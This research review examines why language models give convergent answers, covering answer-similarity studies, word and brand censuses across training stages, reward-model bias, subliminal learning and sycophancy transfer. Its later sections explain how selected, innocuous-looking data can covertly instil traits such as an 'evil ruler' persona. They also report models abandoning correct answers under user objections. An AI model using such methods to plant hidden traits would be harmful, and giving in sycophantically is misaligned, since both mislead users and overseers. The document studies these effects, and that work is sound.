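Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from 25 models. For any two models, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of their answers to the same request was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o averaged 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues did not determine the cause, but suggest shared data and training on text from other models as possibilities.

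A score of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers have the same idea. Jiang and colleagues compared it with random pairs of answers to different requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format even when they express different ideas. They looked through the original answers for pairs with different ideas, such as a metaphor that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and between 20 and 32 percent scored above 0.8.

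Some of the effect remains. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But each pair came from a single model, so this is evidence that models repeat themselves, not that models from different makers give similar answers.

Reading the metaphors themselves gives better evidence of agreement. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors for time formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to, the labels instead showed one favourite and many rare alternatives. A river appeared in 90 percent of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, and weaving in only 3 percent. A river also appeared in 81 percent of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models by Anthropic,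 Google and OpenAI.

Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the models look more alike than most of the other topics would. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be no more uniform than human writers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting metaphors from crowd workers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

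### What 105 models say in one word

Parikh's word census avoids the problem with similarity thresholds because one-word answers either match or don't. Parikh asked 105 models from more than twenty laboratories to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or cheeses, and to pick any word at all. Each model answered each prompt eight times.

When free to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" in 372 of 816 replies, or 46 percent. The next most common word, "apple", appeared 44 times. Oak made up 95 percent of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95 percent for tools. For 28 of the 96 prompts, at least 80 percent of the replies gave the same answer.

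The agreement doesn't seem to come from the instruction to use one word, since oak still led with 95 percent without it. Names of people are an exception. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word replies, but Vincent van Gogh led when models could write more. Small or unusual models don't explain the agreement either, since the 87 models from major laboratories gave "serendipity" 49 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the other 18.

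For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models with people. Around 2004, psychologists had asked American undergraduates to list members of each category and recorded how often each answer came first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69 percent of the models' replies and 36 percent of the students' first answers. Only 31 percent of the students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14 percent of the students but appeared in just 3 of 828 model replies.

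Each student wrote a list, while each model gave eight separate answers, but giving each model a single vote did not close the gap. In the 14 categories with complete human data, the top answer took 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the students'. One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66 percent of the students named their own. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap.

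Models don't seem to choose their favourite words simply because those words are common in pretraining text. Parikh compared the models' answers with word frequencies from several large collections of text, and the favourite was the most frequent of the words they gave for only 14 of the 96 prompts. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would have averaged 12 percent of replies instead of 63 percent. Pretraining could still be the source, but the models would have to learn something more specific than how often a word occurs. For example, lists of people's favourite words may mention "serendipity" far more often than ordinary text does.

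Models also tend to agree on second choices. When they gave a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91 percent of the time. In an earlier version of the census with 44 models, 44 percent of replies to a request for an unusual fruit named durian. Rarer answers are more likely to vary by model family. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unconventional answers came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from their general tendency to give rare answers. The most common favourites seem to come from something that most developers share, and some of the rare ones from choices or data within one laboratory.

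### SFT brings out the common answer

Parikh ran the same prompts 20 times each on open checkpoints from different training stages to see when models begin giving the common answers. The table shows how often each checkpoint gave the answer most common among the 105 models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
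| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

The largest change came at SFT in all three pipelines. In the largest model, SFT added 31 points and DPO added 4. In Tulu 3, the later stages slightly reduced the share.

Some of the rise at SFT occurs only because the model is learning to answer. When given short lists of popular answers, the base models already ranked the most common answer first for 56 to 68 percent of the prompts, compared with the 17 percent expected by chance. The base models come from different developers, so this early agreement does not depend on one developer's data. The agreement fits the view of Fortier and colleagues that SFT reveals and amplifies favourites from pretraining.

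For the remaining prompts, about a third or more, the base model ranked another answer on the list first. SFT left the figure for OLMo 3.1 32B unchanged, but the top answers to individual prompts may have changed.

"Serendipity", by contrast, first appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B after SFT, when it was the model's most common word, at 14 percent of replies. It fell to 7 percent after DPO and 2 percent after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 7B and Tulu 3 never gave it in 50 attempts at any stage, though a true rate of up to about 6 percent could produce that result.

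The final OLMo model's 2 percent is therefore far below the wider panel's 46 percent. SFT can make this word a favourite, but the open pipelines don't show why it remains one in so many commercial models. Commercial developers may use example answers that contain it more often, or their later training stages may strengthen it instead of weakening it.

### Two DeepSeek models with a common ancestor

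DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, V3, but differ in how conventional their answers are. This suggests that pretraining alone doesn't determine this trait. DeepSeek made V3-0324 by giving the V3 base new post-training, which included reasoning text distilled from its R1 model.

V3-0324 had an average surprisal of 1.61 bits in the census, near the middle of the panel. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, the third highest of the 105 models. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times for 35 of the 96 prompts, and V3.2 for only 7. V3.2 sometimes answered Esperanto or Swahili when asked for a language. The two models had different favourites for 40 prompts.

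Parikh correctly attributes the gap to training after the base model, but this training included more than the usual post-training stages. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's technical report, V3.2 began from the base checkpoint of an intermediate version, V3.1-Terminus. It was then pretrained on another 943.7 billion tokens so that it could use a more efficient way of processing long texts. After that, the company fine-tuned it on answers from specialised models and applied reinforcement learning. The comparison can't rule out that the extra pretraining changed the model's tastes, though that wasn't its purpose.

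Temperature may also explain some of the difference. According to DeepSeek's notes on V3-0324, the company's own app uses a temperature of 0.3, and its API adjusts the temperature users request because many leave it at the default of 1.0. If the census used a service that makes such an adjustment, V3-0324's answers would look more uniform than they really are. Parikh repeated part of an earlier version of the comparison with both models on the same service and found the same contrast, but one service can apply different settings to different models.

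At a requested temperature of 0, which should remove most of this problem, V3-0324 scored 1.48 bits and V3.2 scored 2.03, so about a third of the original gap remained. V3-0324's score hardly changed, which could mean that it was already running at a low temperature or that it was very confident in its answers. The remaining gap is good evidence that later training can change which answers a model favours, though most of the original difference came from how widely the two models sampled.

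### Naming a brand and picking one

The census prompts models to name any member of a category, and for most categories no answer is better than another. In the brand study, Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product, using questions that required increasing judgement.

| Question | Categories where the most common brand changed | Replies matching the brand the model usually names |
|---|---|---|
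| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend brands, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

In the last version, the model first answered a request for a recommendation and then the question "Which one would you pick?" The models' answers shifted in the same direction, from market leaders to mostly brands with a specialist or enthusiast following. For example, they changed from Nike to Brooks, Delta to Singapore Airlines, Google to DuckDuckGo, Walmart to Aldi and WhatsApp to Signal. In each of the 12 laboratories with at least three models, the most common brand changed in 55 to 74 percent of categories.

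The market leader, the brand a model would usually name, appeared in 83 percent of its recommendations. When it appeared, it came first 60 percent of the time, but the model picked it only 37 percent of the time. A random choice from a typical list of four would have picked it 25 percent of the time.

Commercial self-interest explains little of this. Anthropic's models did recommend Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models did so in 15 percent. But Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

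These tastes probably matter less when a model has product details to compare. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that strong brand preferences almost entirely determined the choice between otherwise identical products, but disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality. Parikh's questions contain no product details, so brand associations have as much influence as possible. A model with web access could look up such details, but it may not. When Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 a search tool, the model answered all 42 questions without using it.

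### DPO changes the pick

To compare the stages, Parikh used a fixed list of three brands for each category: the one the 102 models usually name, the one they usually pick, and a third that they recommend. After the question "Which one would you pick?", Parikh started the reply with "I'd pick" and read the probability of each listed brand coming next. The table shows the picked brand's share of the combined probability of the picked and named brands, averaged over the 26 categories where the two differ. For example, if a model gave Brooks, the picked brand, 45 percent and Nike, the named brand, 30 percent, Brooks would have a 60 percent share.

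| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Change at DPO, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | about 76% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | 69% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | about 73% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the shares, and Tulu 3's was 68 percent afterwards. All three base models already slightly favoured the brand that finished models pick. In the two OLMo models, SFT weakened that preference before DPO strengthened it. Measured from the base model rather than the SFT checkpoint, the shares rose by about 18, 15 and 10 points by the end of DPO.

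Parikh chose these 26 categories because finished models switch brands in them, so it isn't surprising that open models also switch brands at some point in training. To avoid this selection effect, Parikh also looked at brands in all 42 categories. The more likely the base model was to pick a brand when it had to name one, the less DPO tended to raise that brand as a recommendation. But the correlations were weak (-0.14 to -0.23) and account for at most about 5 percent of the variation. DPO also didn't reduce recommendations of market leaders everywhere. In the 16 categories where the panel kept the usual brand, that brand's share of recommendations did not fall at DPO in any of the pipelines.

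The brand that finished models pick was the base model's second choice in only two or three of the 26 categories, so DPO did not simply move that second choice up to first.

Direct requests for a recommendation show more clearly how much of the preference came from pretraining. In Tulu 3's base model, asking for a recommendation instead of a name multiplied the odds of the picked brand over the market leader by about 5.8. The factor was about 5.5 after SFT, 11.8 after DPO and 9.5 after reinforcement learning. On this measure, pretraining had already tied the preference to advice, and DPO roughly doubled the effect.

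The models' written picks mostly agree with the table. In Tulu 3, the recommended brand's share of written picks rose from 38 percent after SFT to 49 percent after DPO and 55 percent after reinforcement learning. In OLMo 3.1 32B, it rose from 46 to 61 percent at DPO and then stayed there. The exception is OLMo 3 7B, which has the largest change at DPO in the table, but whose written picks barely changed until reinforcement learning. Another model judges part of OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, so the judge model's preferences may still have caused the later change.

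### From ketchup to pesto

The same kind of switch occurs outside brands. In 23 of the census categories, the panel gave one answer when told to name something and another when told to choose. For sauces, the answers were ketchup and pesto, respectively. When told to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5 percent as a base model, 27 percent after SFT and 67 percent after DPO. The probability of ketchup fell from 72 percent in the base model to 6 percent after DPO.

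DPO made pesto the favourite, but SFT added 22 of the 62 points. SFT also multiplied pesto's odds by about 7, slightly more than DPO, which multiplied them by 5.5. Which stage was mainly responsible therefore depends on whether the change is measured in points or in odds.

Pesto is an extreme case. Across the 23 categories, Parikh measured how far using "choose" instead of "name" moved the odds towards the panel's choice. DPO increased this effect by a factor of about 1.5 in OLMo 3 7B, 1.2 in OLMo 3.1 32B and 1.1 in Tulu 3, though the interval for Tulu 3 just reached no change. The base models hardly distinguished between the two words. Their results for brands were very different, perhaps because the web is full of product recommendations but contains little advice on choosing a tree or a smell.

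### What could teach a preference for Brooks?

OLMo 3's preference pairs hardly ever contain recommendations for these brands. Its SFT data contains 43 recommendations for the market leader and only 8 for the brand that models pick. Copying the SFT answers would have taught the models to recommend market leaders such as Nike, but so few examples among more than two million probably had little effect.

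Parikh suspects that the shared favourites come from the models that judged the answers. GPT-4o rated all of Tulu 3's preference data, and a judge can pass on its taste even when the comparisons are about other subjects. Parikh tested this in categories where GPT-4o and Tulu 3's base model favour different brands. DPO moved Tulu 3 towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with an interval from 2 to 14.

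This fits the suspicion but doesn't show that GPT-4o is the source. Most models recommend similar brands, so a move towards GPT-4o's favourites is often a move towards everyone's. A stronger test would use only the categories where GPT-4o's favourites differ from those of the other models. Parikh also had to test the current GPT-4o instead of the version that rated the data. A similar test on OLMo 3 found no clear effect. OLMo 3's data has no single judge, but Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen answers in half of the pairs. DPO moved the 7B model 4 points away from Qwen's brands and the 32B model 3 points towards them, and both intervals included zero.

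There is some evidence that judges score answers differently when people consider them equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models and judge models. The scores matched the human ratings less well among answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to weaken when the answers differ less. But a judge must still choose between two good answers, and if it usually favours the less obvious one, DPO can teach that preference even when no training example mentions shoes.

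### Why the two studies point to different stages

The word census finds the largest change at SFT and the brand study finds it at DPO, but they measure different things. The census compares written answers, so its SFT result partly reflects the model learning to answer. The main brand comparison uses a fixed list, which removes most of that effect. When Parikh used lists in both studies, SFT changed little. The common answer ranked first as often after SFT as before in OLMo 3.1 32B, and brand shares in the three pipelines changed by only 4 to 6 points. SFT seems to make models give their favourites more reliably without changing those favourites much.

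The questions differ too. A model can name a tree without judging whether an oak is better than a larch, but recommending a shoe means judging which one is better, and preference tuning trains the model on that kind of judgement. Whether the model is asked to name something or choose it matters more than the subject, since DPO moved the models towards pesto when they had to choose a sauce, but finished models still commonly favoured ketchup when asked to name one.

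OLMo 3.1 32B fits this division less neatly. When asked directly, without a list, it shifted strongly towards the recommended brands during SFT, and also towards the panel's choices in everyday categories. DPO then increased both shifts. The example answers used in SFT may therefore have taught the model some judgements about what is better before it saw any preference data.

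## How can training pass on a taste that its data never mentions?

OLMo 3's preference pairs contain almost no recommendations for the shoes or browsers in Parikh's brand study, yet DPO on those pairs changed which ones the model recommends. Reward models, teacher models and comparisons between two answers can all pass on a taste that doesn't appear in any training example.

### Reward models keep tastes from their base models

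To make a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, replace its next-token predictions with a single score, and train it on comparisons. Associations the model learned earlier may survive that training and affect the scores.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3 family. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had asked what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same comparisons. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the choice of base model accounted for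 27 percent of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

The newer study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It compared the scores of words that psychologists associate with individual goals, such as success and ability, with those of words about relationships, such as love and friends. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked goal words higher and relationship words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread).

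This difference is relative. The ten highest-scoring tokens of the Llama-based models included an average of 3.7 words about relationships and 2.3 about goals, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models. Size may have contributed to the gap, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

To find where the difference began, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the words as answers. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, which had not been through preference tuning. This is good evidence that the difference predates the reward models, although the pretrained comparison covers only one model from each family.

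### The difference between two models as a reward

The formula for the ideal result of preference tuning gives another way to compare two models. If we know the model before and after tuning, we can solve that formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\pi_1$ is the first model, $\pi_2$ is the second, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a request. The formula works even if nobody trained one model from the other. In that case it gives the implicit reward, which is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. If Gemma answered "Freedom" 10 percent of the time, Llama answered it 40 percent of the time, and $\beta$ were 0.1, the reward for "Freedom" would be about 0.14 higher than for a word that both models gave equally often.

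The raw ratio exaggerates differences between very unlikely answers. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a million in Llama would get a far higher reward than "Freedom", although neither model is likely to produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm of the ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In the example, "Freedom" then scores about 0.35 and the meaningless token about 0.000007.

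They used this measure to compare 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap usually grew with model size. All the models had been instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gap came from pretraining.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. On a second dataset, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. Runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it.

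That figure may not apply to other models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5 favoured words about relationships even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based one remained even with the most data. Public reward models from another team still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its tastes.

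Christian and colleagues did not use the reward models to tune a chat model, so we don't know how much of the difference users would notice. But when $\beta$ is low, a small difference in reward can turn a slight favourite into a default answer. If a developer tuned a Gemma chat model with a Llama-based reward model, Gemma could start to favour freedom during reinforcement learning because of text Meta used to pretrain Llama.

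An inherited taste could also lead a judge to favour answers written by related models, which would help one model family's habits spread. The study doesn't test this, since it scored single words rather than whole answers from different models. GPT-4o's apparent influence on Tulu 3's brand choices could have a similar origin, but OpenAI has not released the checkpoints needed to check.

### Learning to like owls from numbers

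A model can also pick up a taste from another model's answers, even when the answers are about something else. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a teacher model to love owls, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, this student model chose owls more often.

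The size of the effect varies greatly. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on a liking for wolves, using Qwen2.5 7B and 10,000 number sequences. The original model mentioned a wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers about animals. With the right settings, the student did so in 50.4 percent, but only when the test used the fine-tuning system prompt, which introduced the model as Qwen. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9 percent. A liking for dolphins did not transfer at all.

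One explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $d$. To a first approximation, its outputs on the number prompts change by $Jd$, where $J$ records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move in proportion to $J^\top J d$. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

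$$d^\top J^\top J d = \|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, and it moves closer whenever the teacher's change affects the numbers at all. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so the guarantee doesn't hold. The argument also doesn't directly cover a teacher that only has a system prompt, since the prompt doesn't change its parameters.

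Blank, Bhatia and colleagues offer an explanation for this case. They found that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activity. The vector for owls makes the model talk about owls, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in ways specific to that model. A student model can learn to imitate those numbers by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the liking for owls.

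Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they undid the change along the student's own learned vector, more than half of the preference disappeared. The explanation also predicts which tastes will transfer. Adding the vector directly had no effect for four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5 7B (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), and none of those four preferences passed to the student.

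### Does the student need to share the teacher's base model?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models whose pretraining they could compare to test the role of a shared base model in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and trained control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students.

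| What teacher and student shared | Pythia: beat every control | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: beat every control | OLMo: median gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

For Pythia, different data means the same text in a different order, while for OLMo it means different text. The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. Even so, the preference can clearly pass without a shared base model, though usually much more weakly.

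Tang and colleagues also found that a student could learn the teacher's preference from how often each number appeared. They replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's sequences with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. In Pythia, these sequences passed on 40 to 92 percent as much of the preference as the teacher's real sequences did. In OLMo, the figure was 5 to 36 percent, so the order of the numbers, or their relation to the prompt, must have mattered more in OLMo.

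Whether a student learns the preference also depends on its base model's pretraining, so the same fine-tuning data can teach a taste to one model and not to another. In Pythia, number sequences had little effect on students from most checkpoints until fairly late in pretraining, when the effect rose sharply, even though teachers from earlier checkpoints had learned the preference almost perfectly. Some checkpoints were better at passing on a preference than at acquiring one.

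Tastes passed between different models more consistently under a richer form of distillation, in which the student writes text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A liking for bears passed between different base models in 26 of 30 pairings, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The text did not mention bears, but the teacher's probabilities included the word "bear". When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, and it almost disappeared from the smaller to the larger of two Pythia models. Much of the signal in this setting was therefore visible in the probabilities, though not in the text.

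### Is subliminal learning an artefact?

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of LoRA. In their tests, the effect was strongest when the set of parameters LoRA adds was neither too small nor too large, and it vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. The best size depended on the animal, with a preference for cats transferring best with a small set and a preference for eagles with a larger one. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in Pythia while training every parameter, so LoRA isn't necessary. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

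The effect also occurs in models that process images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals and faces passed through numbers from an unrelated visual task, though the strength varied with the animal, the model and how the teacher produced the numbers. The effect usually takes a lot of data. Most demonstrations use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

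SFT on another model's answers uses far more data than that, but the teacher is often unrelated to the student, as when OLMo 3 Think was trained on answers from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The number experiments suggest that patterns specific to those teachers would have passed only weakly. Patterns in ordinary language can pass more easily because words have similar meanings across models from different developers.

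### Many weak hints in ordinary data

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, proposed a more general account that also covers ordinary text. It starts from an observation about the probability a model gives to a response $r$ after a system prompt $s$ and a request $p$. To a good approximation,

$$\log \Pr[r\mid s,p] \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\,\phi(s)\rangle$$

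where $\phi(s)$ is a list of about 10,000 numbers that describes the system prompt, and $\psi(p,r)$ is a list of the same length that describes the request and response. The angle brackets mean that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. This property is called log-linearity.

Each system prompt then corresponds to a direction, and each training example points at least slightly towards or away from it. An answer about tax law might become slightly more probable when the model is told to love owls. Training on that answer alone would have no noticeable effect, but training on thousands of examples that point the same way could make the model behave as if it had the prompt.

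Aden-Ali and colleagues used this to choose examples from an ordinary preference dataset. They scored each pair by how much the system prompt increases the model's preference for the chosen answer $r^+$ over the rejected answer $r^-$:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\Pr[r^+\mid s,p]}{\Pr[r^-\mid s,p]} - \log\frac{\Pr[r^+\mid p]}{\Pr[r^-\mid p]}$$

Suppose a model normally assigns the chosen answer twice the probability of the rejected one, and 2.04 times the probability with the owl prompt. The pair's score is about 0.02, a difference too small for anyone to notice by reading the pair. The scores of ten thousand such pairs add up to about 200. Random errors of about 1 in each score would mostly cancel, adding up to only about 100.

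The researchers trained a student on the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt. Students trained this way came to like an animal, took on the persona of an evil ruler, or replied in a foreign language. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain that the researchers removed examples directly related to the target behaviour and used only English data in the language experiments. The selected pairs also worked on students from different model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that DPO on pairs chosen this way strengthens the targeted trait more than DPO on a random subset.

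The account relies on two simplifying assumptions that Syla and Li state. Fine-tuning must leave the descriptions of requests and responses mostly unchanged, and different models must have similar descriptions. The second assumption fits the results for ordinary text, but it's harder to reconcile with the number sequences, whose effect is much weaker between different models. Perhaps models share descriptions of meaningful sentences but not of random digits.

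The experiments also select data deliberately. They show that an ordinary dataset contains a subset that can teach a liking for owls, but the rest of the dataset may cancel out its effect. A taste can pass by accident only if something makes the dataset as a whole lean toward it.

### What two teachers differ in

Preference training can pass on a taste that its data never mentions when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They used 1,000 factual questions that every tested model got right at first, followed by 11 kinds of objection, from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong. OLMo 3 7B Instruct changed to a wrong answer 12 percent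 of the time after SFT and 32 percent after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

Two Qwen models wrote about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs. The larger model wrote the chosen answers, and it gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone raised the rate at which OLMo 3 gave in to 35 percent. When the chosen and rejected answers were swapped, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Both versions used the same text, so the difference must have come from which answers were marked as chosen.

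The pairs don't show a model giving in to a user. Only 4 percent of the preference dataset consists of longer conversations, and 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact, usually to ask for an update that both answers provide. Chosen answers were also no more agreeable in general. A judge model classified 5.9 percent of them as endorsing the user's position, compared with 6.4 percent of rejected answers. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen answer in just 10.6 percent of cases.

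The implicit reward may explain why the trait can still transfer. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the choices is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. A student that learns this reward learns every difference between the two models, including differences in how they would respond to objections that never occur in the data.

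Blank, Ying and colleagues tested this by training 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers. They predicted each student's sycophancy rate from $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the chosen and rejected teachers give in. This accounted for 76 percent of the variation between students. However, larger models tended to give in more often, so the correlation can't fully separate the effect of a teacher's sycophancy from that of its size or ability.

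Much of the increase comes from contrasting good answers with bad ones. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that use this contrast produced at least as much as DPO. Many pairs each contributed a little. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the effect, and a random 75,000 pairs from the large-over-small half were enough to produce all of it. Choosing pairs by the log-linear score added little over choosing them at random, presumably because nearly every pair already leaned the same way.

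### Why another study blames earlier stages

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) conclude that most sycophancy is already present before preference tuning. They ran three published tests on checkpoints from the training stages of OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. On every test, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92 percent as high as the preference-tuned model. The table compares their results for OLMo 3 7B with those from the test of brief objections.

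| Test | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to brief objections | Not tested | 12% | 32% | About the same |
| Gives in to escalating rebuttals | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

The first two tests measure almost the same behaviour, but the rebuttals in the second escalate to detailed arguments and citations. This stronger pressure may make a model give in when it would have resisted a brief objection, which would hide the effect of DPO. The higher starting rate doesn't explain the difference by itself, because DPO multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.5 in the first test and only 1.15 in the second. The second test also uses different questions, on mathematics and medicine.

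The 92 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds for the test of opinions. Each question has two options, so if the questions were balanced, a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree with it about half the time. The SFT checkpoint had about 68 percent of the final model's agreement above that 50 percent baseline. Most of the later rise came during reinforcement learning, not DPO.

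Yang and colleagues also looked for an internal direction associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. The average was similar for SFT and preference data in two of the three model families, and the SFT datasets were much larger. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't prove the SFT data caused the behaviour. The measure could also miss the kind of transfer seen in OLMo 3, where the two answers in a pair looked equally neutral.

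Human preference data may work differently, because people sometimes reward agreement directly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found that the answers people preferred were slightly more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### Finding the source of a taste

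The training stage at which a taste first appears may only be passing on a difference that arose in other models, even though developers might try to change that stage. In Tulu 3, for example, the official DPO stage slightly reduced how often the model gave in to objections. Blank, Ying and colleagues kept the SFT checkpoint and the DPO requests but replaced the answers with ones by the large and small Qwen models. With those answers, DPO more than doubled how often the model gave in.

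A full explanation of OLMo 3's sycophancy would therefore have to include how the two Qwen models came to differ. The difference could come from pretraining, later tuning or the models' sizes, and OLMo 3's checkpoints can't show which.

The same reasoning suggests a better test of where OLMo 3's brand preferences came from. Parikh checked whether DPO moved OLMo 3 towards Qwen 3 32B's favourite brands and found no clear effect. But DPO should move a student towards whatever the larger model recommends more often than the smaller one does, which may not be the larger model's favourite. Suppose the larger model picks Nike 50 percent of the time and Brooks 40 percent, while the smaller one picks Nike 70 percent of the time and Brooks 10 percent. Both pick Nike most often, but the implicit reward is higher for Brooks, because the larger model picks Brooks four times as often as the smaller one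 does and picks Nike less often. To test this, researchers could ask both Qwen models the brand questions, then run DPO with the chosen and rejected answers swapped and see whether the brand changes reverse.

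## Where do verbal habits such as "delve" and "goblin" come from?

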